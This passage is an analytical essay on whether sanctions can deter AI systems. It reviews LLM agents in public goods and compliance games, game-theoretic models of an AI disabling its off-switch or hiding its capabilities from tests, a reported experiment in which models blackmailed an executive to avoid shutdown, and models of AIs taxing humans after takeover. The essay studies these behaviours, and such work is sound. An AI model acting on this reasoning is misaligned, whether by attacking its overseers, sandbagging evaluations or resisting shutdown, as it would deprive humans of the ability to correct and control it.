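Even a sanction that reaches an AI works only if the AI takes it into account. Researchers have tested whether language models do this in simple games. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation, gave agents a choice similar to the one between raiding and trading. Each day they could farm, trade or fight over resources such as food and land, with survival as their main motive.

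Later studies mostly use the public goods game, which lets researchers compare the agents with human players. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing. In some versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

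Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. Each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In the sanctioning group, it could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. A group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6. If all seven were in one group, an agent that contributed nothing instead of 20 tokens would gain 20 − 20 × 1.6/7, or about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, so six tokens would be enough to deter it, provided that the agents spent them.

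| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design. Humans mainly punished, while all the models preferred to reward. Llama's agents contributed as much as humans but rarely punished. The possibility of punishment may have kept contributions up, as a credible threat would, or the agents may have been inclined to cooperate anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the agents chose their own groups.

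The agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, are more like the AI in Thompson's game. They usually picked the group without sanctions, and one explained that it would contribute nothing because nobody there could enforce cooperation. But reasoning didn't always reduce cooperation, since o3-mini contributed more at its higher reasoning settings. The result for the highest setting comes from a single run.

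Agents also seem reluctant to set up this kind of punishment themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote their own rules in 30 runs across three simulated environments. They never proposed that an agent should give something up to punish another. They always left it to an overseer or the simulation itself to carry out penalties.

Experiments that compare games with and without punishment give conflicting results. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four over ten rounds. Among humans, the chance to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. This may be partly because three of the six sizes punished the agents that contributed more, which would discourage them from contributing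 again. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as deterrence requires, but its contributions still fell slightly.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite effect. In one run without punishment, contributions fell from 46% of the agents' resources to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though the agents punished nobody after the beginning. Punishment was beneficial in every repeated run. The paper presents this as an example of a simulation that worked, so it may not be typical, but it shows that the threat of punishment alone can sustain cooperation among some AI agents.

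Legal penalties also have uneven effects. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. If the fine was $7,200, a buyer who cared only about money would comply when the chance of paying it was above one third. The smallest fine in the experiment was $2,400, and at that level the buyer would never save money by complying.

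Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial when the large fine applied and in 34% of trials when the small fine applied and an audit was unlikely. Deterrence theory predicts this difference, but the model also complied every time when the rule was equally firm and the instructions mentioned no fine. It apparently treated the small fine as a price for breaking the rule. Several other models reacted in the same way to a more neutrally worded rule. Kimi K2.5's compliance, for example, fell from 93% without a fine to 40% with a small one.

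Thompson's AI would behave differently because it would have no reason to comply without a penalty. These models evidently have some other reason to follow rules, and a weak sanction can undermine it. But when the instructions added that another company had paid a fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. In all these trials, however, the company would pay the fine, so Okamoto and colleagues measured how the models weigh their user's losses, not their own.

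Asking a model whether a penalty would deter it is a poor substitute for testing whether it does. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models' answers to hypothetical questions did not predict whether they would cheat on a task. A written cue meant to discourage cheating cut Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95% to 43%, but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, which had most often cited deterrence when they refused to cheat in the hypothetical case.

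Some models may ignore penalties because they don't follow payoffs closely. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with a bargaining game that many models know from their training data. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the second player refuses. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player earned 40 points by refusing, which makes it profitable to refuse any offer below 40. Of twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning used 40 as its cutoff. In another game, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

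A superintelligence would presumably understand its payoffs far better than these models do. Whether or not punishment worked on the models, the results are therefore weak evidence of how a superintelligence would respond to a credible sanction. The tokens also have no use outside the game, so losing them is unlike losing computing power that an AI needs for its goal.

A larger difficulty is that the experimenter guarantees detection and enforcement in these small games by reporting every contribution accurately and deducting every penalty. No agent can hide what it did, refuse a penalty or take over the machine that keeps the accounts. The games can therefore show that penalties fail when agents punish the wrong target, or that a small fine can do worse than none, but not whether humans could detect a superintelligence's offences and make it bear the loss.

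## When the power to punish gives an AI a reason to attack first

An AI that expects punishment can avoid it by behaving well or by disabling whoever would punish it. In Thompson's game, the AI can avoid punishment only by behaving well, because it can't act against the government that might sanction it. A more capable AI might be able to destroy its off-switch or take control of the people who hold it, and the threat of shutdown gives it a reason to do so.

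### A choice between obeying and attacking

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r in each period while it runs under human control. The reward stands for progress towards whatever goal the AI has. In each period, humans shut it down permanently with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead attack once, giving up F in reward. The attack always succeeds, and the AI then earns r in every later period with no risk of shutdown. It gives no weight to harming humans.

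An AI that cooperates earns r now. It earns r in the next period only if humans haven't shut it down, which has probability 1 − p, and it discounts that reward by δ. Each period's expected reward is therefore δ(1 − p) times the one before, and the total is

r / (1 − δ(1 − p)).

An AI that attacks pays F, earns nothing in the current period and then collects its reward without interruption. Its total is

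−F + δr / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50r and attacking is worth 99r − F. Attacking is the better choice for the AI unless F exceeds about 49r, the reward from 49 periods. The 1% risk halves the value of the AI's future, from 100r to about 50r, because the AI faces it in every period.

With δ = 0.5, attacking is never better than cooperating, because even an attack with no cost is worth only r, while a cooperating AI gets r at once and has a chance of more later. The table applies the two formulas to other cases and gives the highest cost, in periods of reward, at which attacking is still better.

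| Chance of shutdown per period | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1% | 48.8 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 10% | 89.8 | 3.7 | Never pays |

In Thompson's game, a harsher threat can only make the AI behave better, but here a greater risk of shutdown makes a patient AI willing to accept greater losses to attack. A patient AI lost almost nothing from the 19-day halt, but it would lose more from a permanent shutdown than a less patient AI would. Patience can also restrain an AI from attacking if it expects to profit from humans for a long time.

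Saklakov also argues that a misaligned AI has an incentive to attack under almost any reward function. He relies on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that the best plan for most goals avoids shutdown. His own formulas don't support so broad a claim, since an AI that is impatient or would lose a lot by attacking does better by cooperating, even if it prefers to keep running.

This result also depends on the assumption that attacks always succeed. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds with probability s and that humans permanently shut down an AI that fails. A free attack is then worth 99r × s to the patient AI in the example, compared with 50r for cooperating, so the AI attacks only if s is above about 51%. Humans can therefore discourage even a free attack by making it likely to fail.

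### Obedience has to be safe

Saklakov's AI faces the same chance of shutdown however it behaves, so this risk is not a sanction. The AI can do nothing about it except attack.

Suppose the AI can also steal, which raises its reward to 1.5 per period. Set r at 1 and δ at 0.99. If humans have a 1% chance per period of shutting down an AI that steals, stealing is worth 1.5 × 50.25, or about 75. The AI's choice depends on the risk it faces when it obeys.

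- If humans never shut down an obedient AI, obeying is worth 100 and attacking is worth 99 − F. The AI obeys.
- If an obedient AI faces a risk of 0.1% per period, obeying is worth 91. That still beats stealing, but the AI attacks if it can do so for less than 8.
- If an obedient AI faces the same 1% risk as a thief, obeying is worth only 50. The AI attacks if F is below about 24 and steals otherwise.

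Humans treat an AI that steals the same way in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat an AI that has done nothing wrong. A sanction deters only if obedience reliably avoids it. This is hard to promise, because there can be false alarms, and a frightened government may shut down every system of a certain kind. Developers also retire well-behaved models when better ones are ready.

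Even a perfectly fair sanction removes only the AI's defensive motive for attacking. Saklakov's AI earns the same r before and after it takes control, but an AI that wants resources would probably earn more once it could take them freely. If control doubled its reward to 2, attacking would be worth 198 − F, compared with 100 for obeying without any risk, so it would attack unless F was above 98. To deter such an AI, humans need an attack to bring it large losses or be likely to fail, or they need to offer it more for cooperating.

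Saklakov adds a game in which humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. He concludes that no peace between them is stable if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because humans who know this won't trust it.

He holds the AI's incentive to attack fixed in this game, but notes that it would grow if the AI expected humans to strike. The earlier numbers show how this could cause a conflict that neither side initially wanted. Suppose the patient AI must give up 20 periods of reward to attack. At a shutdown risk of 0.1%, it would be willing to give up only 8, so it cooperates. If humans grow nervous and raise the risk to 1%, it would give up almost 49, so it attacks. The AI switches from cooperating to attacking at a risk of about 0.27%. Humans may therefore provoke an attack by raising the shutdown risk as a precaution.

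### Why two sides fight when both would gain from a deal

Like the settlers and the tribes, humans and an AI could both gain from a deal that avoided war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational opponents sometimes fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks the same question about humans and AIs.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He accepts that models of this kind don't apply to humans stepping on anthills, because conflict does less harm to the stronger side as the gap in power grows. His argument therefore concerns the period before superintelligence, when humans can still seriously harm an AI. Events in that period could determine whether humans ever face a superintelligence with no leverage over it.

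Fearon finds two main reasons why rational opponents may fail to settle. Each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't and have reasons to mislead the other, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

#### Hidden strength

Overconfidence can rule out every deal, as it did for the tribe that overrated its chances against the settlers. Suppose that humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, and that a war would leave 80 for the winner. If humans think they have a 70% chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, humans expect 56 from a war and the AI expects 48. Those add up to 104, so no division of the 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

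Talking doesn't solve this, because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders refused to make concessions because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI that had found a flaw in its off-switch would have the same problem. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but humans would then fix it.

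Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between humans and AIs. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of winning a war, and the two sides have no past wars to learn from. They may also analyse the same evidence differently. Some humans may not believe an AI can be an opponent at all, and would in effect put their own chance of winning at 100%. In the example, they would then demand at least 80, and the AI would fight if it put its own chance above 25%.

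Fearon's evidence suggests some caution about this explanation. If hidden military strength often caused wars, we would expect leaders to lower their estimate of their chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of leaders doing this in a crisis, though they often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight.

#### The advantage of striking first

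Two sides can agree about their chances and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate in the next round.

Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins 70% of the time. Striking first is then worth 56 to each side, and no division of 100 gives both sides that much, so under any agreement at least one side would do better by attacking first.

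An off-switch could create this kind of first-strike advantage, because humans win if they use it first but may have no second chance if the AI disables it first. A slower sanction, or several independent ways to stop the AI, would make a surprise attack less decisive. Repetition made Thompson's threat more credible when humans couldn't recover stolen zinc, but it can't do so here if the first strike ends the game.

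Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed strongly that attacking first was an advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks these advantages more likely make wars with other causes harder to avoid, because they leave fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

#### A rival that is growing stronger

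A side that is losing power may attack because it can't rely on promises about the future. Suppose humans and an AI now divide 100 every year, and both have a δ of 0.9. War would again destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would keep the rest forever. Humans have a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the AI will have a 70% chance of winning.

If humans fight now, they expect 56 a year, worth 560 in total. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. From next year the AI can expect 56 a year by fighting, so it won't accept less, and humans can keep at most 44. Waiting is therefore worth at most

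100 + (0.9 × 44) / 0.1 = 496,

and humans attack.

Both sides would have preferred a lasting deal. If the AI gave humans 60 every year, humans would get 600 in total and the AI would get 400, which is more than the 240 it expects from a war this year. But next year the AI could demand more, and humans would have to accept. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise only from 30% to 40%, humans could keep up to 68 a year after the first year, so they would wait.

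Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the general condition for war. Fighting breaks out when power shifts between one period and the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. If war destroys a fifth of the resources and both sides are very patient, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause war. Powell shows that first-strike advantages work the same way, because a side that passes up its chance to strike gives its opponent the advantage.

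Humans in this example don't have to fear that the AI will attack them later. Fearon emphasizes that a declining power may fight to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept. He applies this to Germany before the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to hold back once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

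Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of power towards AIs. Developers can make models more capable by using more data and computing power. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow. AIs may also improve other AIs, so that each advance speeds up the next. Fast changes are especially dangerous because they leave little time to negotiate or find allies.

A deal can itself shift power. If an AI lets humans install an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later dispute, so it may refuse even if the rest of the deal is generous. Goldstein thinks a right for AIs to improve themselves raises the same problem, and sees no obvious compromise because even a limited right would shift some power.

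Powell's analysis leaves more room for compromise than this. When a concession shifts the balance only slightly, the two sides can adjust the terms and keep bargaining. War becomes certain only if a single step shifts the balance a lot, again by 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the resources. Humans and an AI might therefore agree on shutdown controls one data centre at a time, even if they couldn't agree on a single switch for everything. This assumes that the steps are small and that each side can see what the other has given up.

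Powell also describes a reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a war that removed the threat for good might cost less. If humans have to spend 3 a year on guards and monitoring, and their δ is 0.9, the present value of that spending is 30. A war that cost 25 and was certain to end the threat would be cheaper. An AI that had to spend resources protecting itself from humans could make the same calculation about attacking them.

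### Punishing without starting a war

An AI may mistake a small sanction for the start of a complete shutdown. Goldstein argues that human enemies limit wars by respecting boundaries that both sides recognize, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits depend partly on each side having something similar to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities.

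He represents the choice as a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other side will fight a limited war, limited war is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Limited war is better only if q is above one half. An AI that was 60% sure humans had begun a total shutdown would therefore choose total war, even if they had meant only to reduce its computing power.

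Fearon thinks rational opponents should usually be able to solve this kind of problem by talking, since both prefer restraint. One remedy Goldstein discusses is to communicate the penalties in advance. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish price lists, and humans could similarly tell an AI what it would lose for each kind of attack. The AI would then also know where the punishment would stop.

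Goldstein's other remedies include better measurement of what AIs can do and limits on how fast they improve. He would also increase trade between humans and AIs, partly through the property and contract rights he has proposed with Peter Salib, so that both sides have more to lose from a war.

### Halting an AI before it becomes too strong

Mohseni applies the problem of changing power to the period when an AI is becoming independent of humans. His model has two stages. After the first, humans can halt the AI's development and keep their existing agreement. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again when the AI is more capable and may need humans less. Humans halt development if they expect the later agreement to give them less than the existing one.

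Suppose the present agreement gives humans 60 and the AI 40. A more capable AI could produce 1,000, and a division that gave humans 100 and the AI 900 would be better for both. But the later AI would need to offer humans only 12, because that is all they would get if bargaining failed. Humans foresee this and halt development, so they miss out on an extra 40 and the AI misses out on an extra 860.

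If the AI could bind itself in advance to give humans the 100, they would let it continue. Mohseni proves that such a commitment would prevent every halt that leaves both sides worse off than they could be. But the commitment has to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. The terms are also set by bargaining, so he advises humans to build commitment devices while they can still halt the AI.

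In his worked example, the AI's capability rises fiftyfold between the two stages. He varies how independent the later AI is and how strong its bargaining position is. When the AI gives human welfare no weight, humans halt in 65% of the cases even though a deal would leave both sides better off. The figure rises to 86% when human welfare has a weight of 0.8 in the AI's goals, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

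Wasteful halts are more common here when the AI partly cares about humans, because the present agreement is then better for humans. At a weight of 0.8, the AI already gives humans all the resources in the first stage, so they have more to lose from a later AI that bargains harder. The percentages are shares of cases in a grid of values that Mohseni chose, not estimates of how likely a halt is.

Humans can use their power to halt an AI only if they know when it is becoming dangerous. Mohseni's next result explains why an AI might prevent them from finding out. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI can hide its ability at some cost, and tests expose the hidden ability with probability η. If continuing to run is worth V to the AI, it hides its ability whenever the cost is less than (1 − η)V.

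For example, suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI, hiding its ability subtracts 5, and tests expose a hidden ability 80% of the time. Honesty gets the AI nothing, because humans halt it, while hiding yields 15 on average (20% of 100, minus 5), so it hides. Tests would have to work more than 95% of the time to change its choice. This result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since humans would otherwise distrust every AI that appeared weak.

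An AI that cares about humans has the same reason to hide if it values continuing to run. In this model, concealment is therefore not evidence of misalignment, and humans can't use a test of ability to tell which capable AIs are safe. Mohseni notes that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on tests, although that doesn't show that a language model would choose to do so for this reason.

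A harsher penalty for hiding would be hard to devise, because an honest AI already faces a halt. Humans could instead reduce what an AI loses by being honest, by letting it keep running under limits after it reveals its ability. If this were worth 30 to the AI, it would no longer gain by hiding, which has an expected value of 15. Mohseni similarly advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. As in Saklakov's model, the threat backfires when the AI can't avoid it by doing what humans want.

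### How language models reacted to replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how language models react to the threat of being shut down. Sixteen models from several developers each acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In the main version, the company was also abandoning the goal it had given the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

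The researchers then kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Some models blackmailed the executive much less often, though Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still did so frequently. When the researchers also removed the threat, blackmail almost disappeared. The threat of replacement was therefore enough to provoke some of the models, although a conflict over goals often made blackmail more likely.

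The scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown. In a separate analysis, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it was in a test. The models may also have been continuing a story that seemed to be leading to blackmail, rather than weighing what they would lose.

The shutdown in these tests was not a punishment for anything the model had done, and good behaviour wouldn't have prevented it. The models were in much the same position as Saklakov's AI. In a closer test of deterrence, researchers would tell a model that it could keep running if it left the executive alone, but that blackmail would get it shut down.

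## Without sanctions: leaving for a rival AI, or being taxed by a single one

Humans can't punish an AI that can disable its off-switch and undo whatever a government does to it. If such an AI played the zinc game once, it would steal, because unpunished theft brings it 10 and buying brings it 1. Thompson argues that the result can change if the game repeats every year, because what the AI takes now affects how much zinc it can get later. Humans may move their production to a rival AI or, if they have nowhere to go, produce less.

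### Moving to a rival

Thompson imagines several equally strong AIs, each controlling its own area and unable to steal from the others. If the local AI steals, humans can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking little enough that humans prefer to stay.

Each year the AI decides whether to trade, steal or skim. Humans see what it did and then do nothing, leave or try to punish it. The table uses the earlier payoffs for trade and theft, and example numbers for the other cases.

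| What happens in a year | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI steals | S_a = 10 | −H_h = −8 |
| The AI skims and humans stay | T_a = 6 | −h_h = −4 |
| Humans have already left for a rival | s_a = 2 | −f_h = −5 |
| The AI trades | E_a = 1 | E_h = 5 |

Humans never try to punish this AI, because it would keep the zinc anyway and the attempt would only add to their losses. If it steals every year, they lose 8 a year by staying. If they leave for the rival, they lose 8 in the year of the theft and 5 in each later year, so they leave. If it skims, they lose 4 a year by staying, so they stay rather than lose 5 under the rival. Thompson assumes the rival takes less than a thief would, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent. He also assumes humans who leave never come back.

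The AI never trades, because skimming always brings it more. Skimming every year is worth T_a / (1 − δ) to it. Stealing brings S_a once and s_a in every later year, so the AI skims if

T_a / (1 − δ) ≥ S_a + δs_a / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S_a − s_a) ≥ S_a − T_a.

The left side is the discounted difference between what the AI gets in a year of stealing and what it gets in a year after humans have left. The right side is what it gains this year by stealing instead of skimming. With the example's numbers, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. At 0.4, skimming is worth 10 and stealing about 11.3.

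The threat to leave for good is less secure than it looks. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that a party that has broken an agreement can apologize and propose going back to it, and that punishments in repeated games often don't survive such an offer. After a theft, the AI could offer to skim again, and humans who believed it would rather lose 4 at home than 5 under the rival. If they came back after one year away, the AI would have gained 4 in the year of the theft and lost 4 a year later, so the theft would benefit it at any δ below 1. Staying away for two years would deter it only if δ were above about 0.62.

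### Who can leave

The idea that people can discipline a government by moving comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956). The paper describes families choosing among American suburbs with different taxes, schools and beaches. Families reveal what they want from local government by moving to the town they like best, much as shoppers reveal what they want by what they buy. The model assumes that people move freely, know how the towns differ, have many to choose from, and live on dividends, so that no job ties them to a place.

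These assumptions fit zinc mining poorly, because miners who leave can't take the mine with them. Suppose the AI would still get 5 a year from the mines after people left, instead of 2. The condition becomes 5δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims only if δ is at least 0.8. If it would still get 6, it steals no matter how patient it is.

Cato Unbound's *Anarchy Bound* (2007) argues that human rulers could extort more easily when most wealth was in land. Owners of capital can take much of it with them, which lowers the gains from extortion but also gives rulers a reason to build larger states and stronger barriers to exit. An AI would have the same reason. If a generous rival forced it to limit its skim to 4 a year, and it could take 6 from people who had nowhere to go, it would be willing to spend up to 2 a year to keep them in. Closing a border seems easier than becoming immune to every government's sanctions,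 which this AI has already done.

### Whether rivals would compete

The AIs could also agree not to compete. Thompson lists collusion among the ways humans might lose the option to leave, and the patience he emphasizes makes collusion more likely. Suppose two AIs each rule half of humanity and agree to take 6 a year each. One of them could offer slightly better terms, attract everybody and collect almost 12 for a year. Once the other responded, competition would leave each with 2 a year. Keeping the agreement is worth 6 / (1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 12 + 2δ / (1 − δ), so both keep it if δ is at least 0.6. In these examples, an AI patient enough to collude is always patient enough to skim, so humans benefit from its restraint but gain little from having a rival AI to move to.

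Mohseni notes that AIs may bargain as a single party even without an agreement if they are copies of one model or if one developer runs them all.

Rivals might instead fight over humans. Skaperdas doubts that rulers who live by force would attract people by offering low taxes, because nothing binds a ruler to its offer once people have arrived. *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation* reaches a similar conclusion about privately owned communities, where the owner profits most by breaching tenants' contracts to extort them.

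In Skaperdas's model, each ruler hires guards to control producers and warriors to take producers from other rulers. New rulers enter as long as entry is profitable. When entry is free and fighting is effective enough, half the population ends up producing, an eighth works as guards and three-eighths as warriors. Producers are no better off than if each had to fend off bandits alone, because the fighting uses up everything that organized protection saves. Konrad and Skaperdas find that welfare can be even lower than without any state.

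AIs would probably fight with machines rather than human warriors, but those machines would need metal and energy, which would give each AI a reason to take more from the humans it controls. Patience also makes this worse because, as Skaperdas explains, rulers who care more about the future fight harder when the winner of a war gains a lasting advantage.

Human rivals have sometimes found ways to stop fighting. The clans of late medieval Genoa hired an outsider each year to keep order. The outsider had too little power to help one clan dominate the others, and Skaperdas reports that the arrangement seems to have worked for decades. AIs that made a similar arrangement would waste less on war. They would also be well placed to agree on how much to take from humans.

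Even strong competition between AIs can raise humans' share of resources only up to a limit, which Mohseni derives from a model in which AIs bid for humans as partners. The winning AI can produce κ with all resources, while an AI without human help can produce only κθ, where θ is its independence. If the winner gives humans a share x of the resources, it keeps κ(1 − x). It will therefore raise its bid until κ(1 − x) equals κθ, which happens at x = 1 − θ.

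For example, suppose an AI produces 100 with human help and 70 without it. Competition can raise the human share to at most 30%. If the AI produces 95 without help, the limit is 5%, and if it produces 100, humans get nothing, however many AIs are bidding. Competition can raise the price of human work towards what the work is worth to an AI, but it can't make the work worth more. Similarly, Thompson's skimming AI has no reason to keep humans whose zinc it doesn't need.

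### The bandit who settles down

If a single AI dominates, humans have no rival to leave for. Thompson bases this case on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily and used his army to fight bandits, including White Wolf's large roving army. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from them continuously while the bandits soon moved on.

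Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since another bandit will take whatever it spares. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit, which stays and keeps other thieves out, can collect more in total by taking only part of each harvest, because people then have a reason to plant the next one. It also gains by protecting them and paying for things that make them more productive. Olson calls this stake in its subjects' future output an *encompassing interest* and compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

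McGuire and Olson turn the argument into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1998, first published in 1996). Skaperdas observes that their model doesn't include time, so it doesn't formally show that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one. A repeated game like Thompson's allows that comparison.

How much a stationary bandit takes depends on how people respond to taxes. Suppose people would produce 24 units of zinc a year without taxes, and that output falls in proportion to the tax rate.

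| Tax rate | Output | The AI takes | Humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 25% | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI chooses a 50% tax rate because that collects the most. Humans keep a quarter of what they would have had without the tax, though they also work less. Olson thinks the French Bourbon kings, the Spanish Habsburgs and the late Roman Empire all taxed at about the rate that collects the most, or higher.

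Thompson's taxation game has the same payoff structure as the exit game. If the AI taxes, it gets T_a every year, which is 6 in the example. People produce in the expectation of a 50% tax, and if the AI instead seizes nearly everything they produced, it gets S_a = 10 once. People then see little point in producing, so the AI gets s_a = 2 in each later year. As in the exit game, the AI taxes if δ(S_a − s_a) is at least S_a − T_a, which here again requires a δ of at least 0.5.

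Humans make no moves in this game. They affect the outcome only by working less when they expect to lose everything, which is why s_a is low. They also do worse after a theft than in the exit game, where they could escape to a rival that took less. The single AI takes whatever they still produce, every year.

#### What the AI would spend on its subjects

Thompson suggests that a patient AI might even nurture humans. At a tax rate of 50%, it gets half of any increase in output, so it would build a road costing 1 if the road raised output by more than 2. People would want the road if it raised output by more than 1, so the AI would build some roads, but fewer than people want.

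He applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people outright would feed, educate and treat them as far as this increased what it could extract from them over time, and it would gain nothing from cruelty that lowered their output. This incentive protects only people whose work is worth more to the AI than their upkeep, and gives it no reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work. As a precedent, Olson mentions that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

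#### Promises nobody can enforce

The AI might do even better by limiting its own power. Suppose miners can dig a new shaft that costs them 4 and yields 10. With a 50% tax they keep 5, so they gain 1 by digging. But if they see a 30% chance that the AI will seize everything, they expect to keep only 3.5, which is less than the shaft costs. They don't dig, and the AI loses the 5 it would have collected. Thompson therefore expects that an AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or fair procedures before it takes anything, as some human rulers have done.

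The commitment is hard to make believable. Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because an autocrat by definition can overrule every judge. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property. An AI could bind itself only by giving somebody else the power to stop or penalize it, which would give humans, or whoever held that power, something close to a sanction. If the AI could take that power back whenever it liked, the miners would be no better off.

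### When one ruler is worse than disorder

*A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak 2001) shows that a state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends can leave people poorer than either organized banditry or anarchy would, contrary to Olson's suggestion that people should prefer a stationary bandit to anarchy. Such a state may provide protection and other services, but it chooses those that raise revenue, and once taxes have adjusted, people can be worse off with these services than without them. In the paper's 1997 version, similarly pessimistic conclusions hold for a long-lived king whose subjects form expectations about future taxes. This matters here because the AI's long life is supposed to make it a tolerable ruler.

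A useful service can leave people worse off if it also makes their output easier to tax. In a simple example, farmers harvest 10 sacks from scattered fields and hide much of the crop, so the ruler takes only 3 and they keep 7. The ruler then builds a canal. The harvest rises to 14, but all the fields now lie along the water, where collectors can count every sack. The ruler takes 8, and the farmers keep 6.

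In Skaperdas's model, a single ruler can leave people worse off in another way. Each producer divides the day between guarding and producing. Someone who guards for a fraction x of the day produces 1 − x and, under anarchy, protects a share x of that from bandits. Producers do best by guarding for half the day, which leaves them with ½ × ½, or 0.25. A ruler who is no better than bandits at taking things leaves producers with the same 0.25 and keeps all the gains from better order.

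Suppose the ruler is better at taking output, so producers can keep only a share x² of what they produce. They guard for two-thirds of the day and end up with 4/9 × 1/3, or about 0.15. Total output is still higher than under anarchy, but the producers lose 40% of their income. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding and taking things than any human ruler. If producers could keep only a share x¹⁰, they would guard for ten-elevenths of the day and end up with about 0.035.

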